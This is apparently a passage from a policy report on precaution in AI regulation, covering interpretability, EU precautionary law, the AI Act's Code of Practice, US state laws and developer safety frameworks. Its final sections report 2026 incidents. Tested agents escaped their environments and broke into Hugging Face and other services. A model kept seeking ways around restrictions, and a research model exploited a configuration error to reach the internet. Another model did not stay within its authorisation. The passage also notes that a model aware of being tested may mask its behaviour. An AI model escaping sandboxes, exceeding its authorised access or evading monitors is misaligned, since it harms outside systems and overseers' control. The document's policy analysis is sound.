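Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Both rules target avoidable opacity. If no interpretable model can do the task, her ban would still allow the black box, and Nakao's argument addresses this situation.

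Most of Rudin's evidence comes from predictions based on tidy data such as ages and arrest records, and writing text is a different kind of task. One way to make a model interpretable is a concept bottleneck, which makes the model express its input as concepts that people understand and base its answer on those. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), most such work on language has concerned classifying texts or controlling a model. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that a strict bottleneck can discard information the task needs, but if designers let information flow around the concepts, the explanation no longer covers everything the model uses.

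A more ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, a text-writing model with about eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, drew up a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained the model to use them. Just before it picks a word, the model breaks its internal state into named concepts and a remainder, so that for each candidate word

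score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of the remainder

This sum is exact, unlike the approximations that researchers make after training. In a hypothetical example, the word "incubate" scores 5, with 3 points from "cell culture", 1 from "laboratory methods" and 1 from the unnamed remainder. A developer can weaken a concept and see what the model writes instead.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also found that the design's disadvantage did not grow with scale, and that the models became easier to interpret by every measure they used. These are the developer's own results, and the model is far smaller than the leading ones, but the results count against the assumption that a capable language model must be as opaque as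 today's.

The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to word. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts activate, and people can't easily follow how. A developer who sees that "cell culture" contributed to "incubate" learns something about that sentence, but not whether a cleverly worded request would produce a dangerous procedure.

Rudin's advice may be more useful for parts of a task. A health service could use a language model for the conversation and a short published formula to calculate the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function. The model might still misread the weight, but a pharmacist could check every later step. The pathogen threat has no comparable fix, because the general knowledge of biology that makes the model dangerous also makes it useful to biologists.

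### Accountability without explanations

Complete transparency might still fail to make anyone accountable. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limitations of transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). For instance, an organisation can hide a damaging fact among many published records, or openly admit a fault and carry on because nobody has the power to stop it. Ananny and Crawford would examine how people, companies and software work together, rather than only the inside of the software.

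Nakao cites them and agrees that transparency is not enough, but still thinks it helps. They go further and consider looking inside a system sometimes unnecessary as well as insufficient. If they are right, opacity does not by itself prevent accountability. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) similarly argues that accountability for opaque systems depends less on understanding their internal logic than on rigorous procedures that others can audit. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, investigated complaints and followed its own release policy without explaining any of the system's outputs.

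Such audits are good for holding a company responsible for carelessness but less useful for establishing that a model is safe, because an auditor can confirm that the developer ran a test without knowing whether the test would have found the danger. Someone also has to read the results and press the company about them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there is no algorithmic accountability without such a "critical audience".

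### Rules for uses or rules for the technology

AEI would have regulators write rules for specific applications instead of general rules for the technology. Howell (2024) explains why in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, also written for AEI: nobody can list a generative model's harms in advance, so rules based on assessing known risks cannot prevent the unexpected ones. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while people learn, and recommends preparing to compensate for it, for example through insurance.

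Nakao assumes much the same ignorance but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Nakao argues that assessing one application shows only one aspect of the technology, so a regulator who assesses each use separately will miss its general risk.

Suppose 1,000 services run on the same model, and each has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the failures have separate causes, about ten services fail in a typical year. If they all come from one flaw in the model, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, and the regulator of any one service sees the same 1% risk. Only someone who studies the shared model or compares the services could tell which case applies.

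Application rules also do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because people who want a chatbot's help with weapons won't apply for a licence. But AEI's approach is clearly better for dealing with wrong drug doses, because a health regulator knows what a safe dose is and who will take it.

General rules can also be clumsy. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) describes a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every road locomotive with a red flag. According to AEI, people learned to think of these vehicles as slow, and after the law's repeal in 1896 more people were harmed because they did not get out of the way in time. AEI gives no figures for this, but its point that precautions can keep people from learning is reasonable. Like Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, though, it is harder to apply to catastrophes. Insurance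 is also harder to apply to them, since insurers set prices from past claims.

Nakao offers nuclear energy as a precedent for rules about a whole technology. Countries have agreements on particular uses, such as weapons, and also basic agreements on how to manage the technology and its waste. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one would lack the nuclear agency's means of verification, because AI capabilities cannot be physically counted. This is a serious problem for an agreement to limit what models can do, but less serious for duties that leave evidence, such as keeping logs and protecting weights from theft.

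Regulators can make rules for both general-purpose models and the systems people build with them. The EU's AI Act already distinguishes the two, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. The case for regulating the model itself is strongest when the danger carries over into every use, as with copied weights or a shared flaw.

### What citizens could decide

Nakao proposes using consensus conferences, citizen juries and online discussion platforms to settle which risks are acceptable. Experts and organised groups have dominated the debate so far. Nakao suspects that other people stay out because the technology is hard to understand and they feel no immediate danger from it.

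Experts have no special authority over what counts as a catastrophe or how much benefit people should give up to avoid one, and Steel's version of the precautionary principle left both questions open. A citizens' jury could help answer them, though it could not supply the probability that the pathogen tests failed to establish. It could decide, for example, whether a developer may publish a model's weights while its testers still disagree about a pathogen risk. The jury would do better to decide this in advance than to judge each model, since developers might release several new ones while it was still hearing evidence.

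Nakao does not say whether anyone would have to follow the jury's answer. Even if a jury in Japan accepted the risks of an open-weight release, it could not accept them on behalf of people in Brazil, who could be harmed by copies of the same weights.

### Opacity without a threat

Opacity alone is a poor guide to danger. A large neural network that only wrote limericks could be as opaque as the developer's model and give nobody reason to fear it, while a printed manual for making nerve gas is transparent and very dangerous. Opacity can be a fault in itself when an institution owes someone reasons, as when a court refuses parole, but the objection then is to unfairness and would hold even if the system never made a mistake.

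Opacity removes one way of addressing concerns about a threat that is already plausible. An engineer can dismiss a worry about a bridge by showing how the bridge carries its load. The developer of an opaque model cannot do the equivalent, so it owes the public other evidence, such as tests for the particular danger, records from limited use and outside audits. If these show that the danger is small, the developer can reasonably release a model that nobody understands, just as doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works.

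Opacity adds to the case for holding back when other evidence cannot settle whether a model is safe and a mistake would be grave and irreversible. The developer would be in that position if it published the weights now. If it instead offers hosted access and blocks questions about pathogens, it can keep collecting evidence as long as the blocks hold.

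## How the law turns precaution into duties

A developer needs no one's permission to keep a model on its own servers because nobody can tell whether the weights are dangerous, but a government that wants to require this needs legal grounds, which the developer can challenge in court. Since the 1990s, European judges have been working out how much evidence precautionary restrictions require, mostly in disputes over food and farming.

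### The evidence a European regulator needs

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only in their provisions on the environment. *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends it to human, animal and plant health. The communication is guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and cannot change the treaties or legislation.

Under this guidance, officials can invoke the principle once someone has identified a potentially harmful effect and scientists have evaluated the risk as fully as they can but still cannot determine it with enough certainty. Officials can take a warning seriously even if only a credible minority of scientists supports it. What to do next is a political decision, because science cannot settle how much risk a society should accept. Officials may ban the product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

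In a 2003 case about genetically modified maize, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained how strong the evidence must be. Monsanto and other companies had notified the Commission that they would sell products such as cornflour under a simplified procedure for foods "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. In 2000 an Italian scientific institute found traces of protein from the inserted gene in the flour. The institute did not consider the traces a health risk, but Italian scientific bodies disagreed about the products' safety. Italy suspended trade in the products, and the companies sued.

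The judges left it to an Italian court to decide whether the flour was equivalent to ordinary flour. A country cannot base a suspension on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on general reasons, according to the summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003). It needs specific evidence from which it can reasonably conclude, using the most reliable science available, that the measure is necessary. But it can act before the danger is proven to be real and serious, even if poor data make a full risk assessment impossible. A lower EU court had applied nearly the same standard in cases about antibiotics in animal feed, according to *Precautionary principle*, a review of its rulings.

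A hypothetical risk is not enough to justify precautionary measures, because anyone can imagine one for any product. Manson used his catastrophe principle to raise this problem. In trade, a country could invent dangers to keep out foreign goods, and the Commission wrote its guidance partly to prevent such disguised protectionism.

These rulings apply to AI only by analogy. On that analogy, a regulator could not restrict the developer's model merely because AI might be dangerous or because nobody understands how large models work, since both reasons apply to every large model. The pathogen tests are more specific, because they show that this model does well on some expert questions about a danger with a known mechanism. They would probably justify a temporary restriction, although a court might ask why the regulator had not first ordered a better test, such as a trial with novices.

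The Court also said that a difference between the flour and ordinary flour would call for a risk assessment, but would not show that the flour was unsafe. Similarly, an AI model's opacity could reasonably justify requiring an assessment, but would justify a restriction only if the assessment left a specific danger unresolved.

Another part of the ruling helps regulators. The judges asked for less evidence from Italy partly because the simplified procedure involved only a limited safety analysis before sale, and partly because the suspension was temporary. A general-purpose AI model can enter the European market without any official approving it. By the same reasoning, a regulator should need less evidence to impose a temporary restriction on such a model than on a drug that has already passed clinical trials.

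### What proportionality allows

Even with enough evidence to act, the regulator must choose a proportionate measure, one no more burdensome than the threat warrants. According to the European Commission, officials should consider milder measures that protect people equally well, and should not aim for zero risk, which rarely exists. A total ban can be excessive, though it is sometimes the only possible response. The regulator should therefore allow a developer to offer hosted access to its model with filters if this would prevent misuse as well as a ban would. If users can easily get around the filters, hosting no longer offers equivalent protection.

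A measure can be proportionate even if the harm is years away. The communication points out that people can reduce some risks only "at the time of exposure", even if the effects will take ten or twenty years to appear. For published weights, the corresponding moment is the first download. A regulator could therefore justify acting before publication to prevent misuse that might come years later, provided it had specific evidence of the danger.

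Officials must also compare the good and bad effects of acting with those of not acting. They should give public health more weight than economic interests, so the developer's lost revenue would count for less than the danger of an epidemic. But harm to patients who go without treatments is also a public health concern. Sunstein's objection that precaution itself harms people is therefore relevant to the European test, although the test does not specify how many delayed treatments would outweigh a given chance of an epidemic.

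Precautionary measures are provisional. They last as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, which may be much longer than expected. The Commission wants research to continue and officials to review the measure in light of the results, so that a provisional ban does not become permanent through neglect.

The European default on the burden of proof is milder than the Wingspread Statement. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers or public authorities must show that the product is dangerous. Officials can shift the burden to the producer as a precaution, but only case by case. The question for AI is whether legislators have treated it more like a medicine or an ordinary product.

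### How precautionary the AI Act is

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, regulates "high-risk" systems for uses such as hiring, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The strictest of these duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society.

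The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This presumption is precautionary because the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous before the duties apply, and it is up to the developer to argue that its model is an exception. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are mostly what Casper and colleagues call process rules, and a developer does not need a licence to release its model.

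Some legal scholars nonetheless find, with good reason, that the Act lacks a clear precautionary framework. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much like Wynne's formula, but the developer has no reliable probability for the pathogen threat. The term "reasonably foreseeable" also excludes harms nobody has thought of. The Act has nothing like the *Monsanto* test, which would guide a developer or regulator when a serious assessment is inconclusive.

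### The Code of Practice as a working mechanism

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that gives developers more guidance. Independent experts drafted the part about systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

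The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance another way. The Code also states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

In Recital (g) of the Code, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks when the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". The only practical conclusion in the recital is that developers should take current trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks. So a developer should consider what its model could do once millions of people use it, even if a small trial has gone well. The duty to hold back a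 model comes from the Code's main measures, not the recital, and those measures never mention the principle.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The pathogen threat falls under the first, so the developer could not leave it out just because its test results were ambiguous.

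For other risks, the signatory considers several characteristics. Appendix 1.2.2 lists six contributing ones, including how quickly a risk can materialise and whether it is "difficult or impossible to reverse", meaning that the resulting changes are permanent or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. Like Sunstein, the drafters treat irreversibility as partly a matter of how much it takes to undo the change. But irreversibility does not automatically require a stricter test or a larger safety margin.

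Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code lists a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with how a developer releases a model and how easily attackers can remove its safeguards. The Code does not specify how much explainability is appropriate, and a developer can release an opaque model if it can justify the overall risk. An opaque model that only wrote limericks would fall outside the Code because it would lack the advanced capabilities required for coverage.

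Signatories must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about changes that affect whether safeguards work. The Code's example is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. Such a report should include information like the decline in monitorability that OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-6 Astra.

### The safety margin and the rule against proceeding

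To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory first defines measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of what the model can do. Measure 4.1 then requires a safety margin between the accepted risk and the danger threshold to allow for errors. The margin must account for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may not have brought out its full abilities, and that people may get around its safeguards.

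Suppose the developer decides that its model would be too dangerous if it raised novices' success at a harmless laboratory procedure by 20 percentage points. It runs a trial and measures an increase of 12 points, which is acceptable without a margin. If the developer keeps a margin of 10 points because the trial was small and future users may have better tools, its limit drops to 10 points and the result is unacceptable. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number, so another developer could choose a margin of 5 points and release an identical model.

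Toxicologists have long done something similar. When they set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical, they divide the dose that seemed safe in animals by a safety factor, which is larger when the data are poor. In 2000, the European Commission classed such factors as ordinary scientific prudence and reserved the precautionary principle for cases where the data are too thin to apply them. The Code's margin counts as prudence under that classification as long as the developer has a meaningful measurement. If the developer's tests barely measure a danger, it would be guessing at both the result and the margin.

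Measure 4.2 covers that situation better. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must keep it off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess it again. The rule also applies when they develop a model further or use it internally.

The Code requires the developer to determine that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, so inconclusive test results count against release. If the Code instead prohibited releasing a model whose risks were unacceptable, the developer could release its model until somebody established the danger. Like the Wingspread Statement, the Code puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer has to show only that the risks are acceptable, not that the model is harmless.

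The rule's main weakness is that each developer defines "acceptable" for itself. Signatories have to justify their criteria, and the AI Office can question them, but the Code sets no maximum probability of an epidemic. The Code lets a developer rate a risk as "moderate" without giving a number, which may be more honest than inventing a percentage. The developer could then decide that moderate risks are acceptable. A developer with lax criteria can therefore satisfy the rule more easily than a cautious one.

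The timing also favours the developer. It must give the AI Office its full safety report by the time it releases the model, but can sometimes deliver it up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim version. By then anyone may have downloaded the weights, and a recall order cannot retrieve private copies. Samwald and colleagues do list staged access as an example of a safeguard, including "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially", and require safeguards to suit the developer's release strategy. A developer planning an open-weight release should therefore have to show that its safeguards can withstand fine-tuning, a test that all the models in TamperBench failed.

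Competitors can weaken one of these duties. Under the Code, a signatory need not protect a model from theft if a more capable model is openly downloadable. This makes sense because thieves could use the open model instead, but a single reckless release can also relieve many other companies of the precaution, including those whose models have a dangerous ability that the open model lacks.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

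When a precaution fails, the Code gives signatories a deadline for telling the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

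Death is irreversible, yet it allows a longer delay than a disruption of the electricity supply. This order seems sensible if the aim is to limit further damage, because a failing power grid or a stolen model can endanger many more people within days.

All four deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the Medicare breach had happened in the EU, OpenAI would have had about five days to report it after its discovery in August, but the Code's deadline would not have started in the weeks before. Samwald and colleagues recognise this problem and require developers to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs, because it may otherwise be overwritten or lost. The report also goes to officials, not necessarily to the victim, who may be the only one able to restore a backup in time.

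### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

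The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

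When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced". That was an exaggeration, because an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The duties for general-purpose models are unaffected, but the postponement leaves people without some of the Act's protections against systems that make decisions about them.

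In October the Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations during tests, including whether any victims were in the EU. Investing.com's *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten* reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might not begin until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies. The Act has exemptions for research, but the Commission may argue that the companies assessed the risks of their internal research badly. That argument would test how far the Act's precautionary duties apply before a model is released.

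Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for digital policy, said companies' warnings might be partly marketing, but a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her remarks were reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is a fair political challenge, but using it as a legal test would give companies another reason to keep quiet about dangers. The Code is better designed in this respect because it requires developers to document a risk whether or not they want to talk about it.

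An EU ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent has applied since 2 December. National authorities and the AI Office will enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban is harsher than anything in the Code, but it is preventive rather than precautionary, since nobody doubts that these systems cause harm. European legislators have so far been more willing to ban proven harms than to set limits for uncertain catastrophes.

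### Who has to prove what in the United States

American states have moved towards disclosure. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without that prohibition. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

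Under SB 53, the developer in our example would have to publish a framework describing how it handles pathogen risks, but would not have to prove its model safe. If it released the weights after inconclusive tests, California's attorney general could sue it for violating that framework or misleading the public. If the framework permitted such releases and the developer described the tests honestly, the state would have little basis for a suit under SB 53.

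New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced this ban with duties close to California's. Developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor can be more demanding than a state official who sees only published documents. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that ignored its auditor would mainly risk harm to its reputation.

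| Rules | What the developer has to show | Could it publish the weights after inconclusive tests? |
|---|---|---|
| EU law on medicines, for comparison | That the product is safe, before anyone may sell it | No |
| EU Code of Practice | That the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, with a safety margin | Only if it can still justify calling the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | That it has published a framework and follows it | Yes, if its framework allows this |
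| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Yes, if its framework allows this |
| White House accord | That it has internal controls, to an outside auditor | Yes, since the accord is not binding |

The European and American approaches are more alike than they look in the table. In both, the developer decides what counts as too dangerous, and officials mostly check whether the developer keeps to that decision. Under the European approach, the developer must also defend its decision to a regulator that can order it to withdraw the model.

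### Whether international law already requires action

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate AI, even without an AI treaty. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, which would bind states regardless of which treaties they have signed. Human rights law also requires states to protect people's lives, including by taking active measures against threats. Combining the two, they conclude that states must act to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though nobody has proved that the risk is real.

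The first step, recognizing precaution as a legal principle, is the most disputed. In 2000 the European Commission called precaution a "full-fledged and general principle of international law", citing its appearance in agreements on climate, biodiversity and marine pollution. The Commission had an interest in this conclusion because two years earlier it had relied on the principle at the World Trade Organization to defend a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States replied that precaution was only an "approach", and Canada called it an emerging principle. The WTO's appeal judges declined to settle the question, and the EU lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

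Later courts have been cautious too. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said a precautionary approach might help interpret a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay about a shared river, but did not reverse the burden of proof. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it as a legal duty. A trend is weaker than an established rule, and both cases concerned the environment.

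Even if precaution is a general principle, its effect depends on which version binds states. The Rio version, which later treaties often copied, does not require anyone to act, so a positive duty to regulate AI would have to come mainly from the right to life. Courts usually give governments considerable freedom in how they protect that right, since governments also have to protect people from diseases, crime and much else. Precaution could still strengthen the argument for a duty to regulate AI by preventing governments from using a lack of proof to justify waiting.

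Such a duty would also leave open what states must do. One government might require a licence for every advanced model, while another required only safety reports and screening of DNA orders, and both could claim to have acted. A court could more easily rule against a state that had done nothing than decide whether a developer should have kept its model's weights private.

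## What developers do when they cannot rule out a danger

Developers make most decisions about danger tests with ambiguous results themselves, without a court or regulator, and usually under a policy they have published in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and traces the idea to 2023. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December.

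### Treating a possible danger as a real one

These policies follow roughly the same steps. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add stricter safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further.

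Developers need a rule for ambiguous results. Under Anthropic's policy, the stricter safeguards apply if a model has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the first use of this approach, in May 2025. The company released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to prevent weapons misuse and the theft of weights, although it had not established whether the model needed them.

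The safeguards were fairly narrow. Classifiers monitored conversations and blocked long, detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the computers storing the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file and might be noticed. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. It also wanted to practise using them before a model certainly needed them, which would have been a good reason to use them even if Opus 4 had been harmless.

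OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. By then the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

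OpenAI asks whether it can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, while Anthropic asks whether the model is far enough below it, a requirement much like the EU Code's safety margin. Under either wording, an inconclusive test counts against the model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy that developers can copy, presumes that a model is dangerous if it performs about as well on similar biology tests as models whose developers took a precautionary approach to biological risk. It lists Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as such models. The developer would not publish the new model's weights unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicated that it was not dangerous. METR does not necessarily endorse every rule in the sample. If the developer in our pathogen case adopted this one and its model scored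 about as well as Opus 4, it would have to keep the weights private even while its testers still disagreed.

The rule's weakness is that developers can rarely rule out a danger, since a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. As models improve, each new one is likely to trigger the rule, and the threshold stops distinguishing between them. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. "Cannot rule out" is far too strict a standard for safeguards, because no developer can rule out that somebody will get around its filters.

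### From the Hugging Face incident to the release of Astra

The frameworks paid most attention to release, but in July 2026 the danger arose during a test. OpenAI agents being evaluated for hacking ability broke out of their controlled environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. The public had no access to the model responsible. OpenAI also reported that another model it was testing internally had kept looking for ways around its restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

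OpenAI already monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack. This means the company had protected its products better than its own experiments.

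A few weeks later a different model raised a separate concern. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out "Critical" abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

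- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

While its evaluations were still preliminary, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use in which Astra could act through other software.

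On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed a longer list of precautions. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training rewards its successes, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also applied the "cannot rule out" rule on a small scale in its new monitoring system. If the system detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerted staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

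On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that it might have seen those flaws during training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

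When OpenAI released Astra that month, it at first let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", partly because Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test that used tricks to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse more than one in twelve of these requests, though an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and account checks.

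In another test, which imitated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way elsewhere, but a model that recognises that it is being tested could produce the same result.

### The second pause and the model OpenAI held back

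On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was still in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to 20 September, which fits that timeline better than the 2 September date in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

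OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of its agents try to escape from the research environments. Some succeeded. They found unknown flaws in the software, reached the live internet, and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected by the monitors. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later found several more vulnerabilities, according to NDTV.

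Gan held that a delay is useful only if someone learns or repairs something during it. OpenAI met that condition, but the results suggest that 11 days was a short time for the job. The company has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also built a central control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of a command.

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra as well. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The decision was not based on a new capability threshold.

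| What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 | To secure research systems after the Hugging Face incident |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, until each task met the standard | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To test safeguards and gather evidence about behaviour |
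| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model had reached the internet |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released a successor instead | The model did not reliably stay within its authorisation |

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI systems. In a test on recent browser flaws, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In an outside evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra could not break into any fully protected target and left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved.

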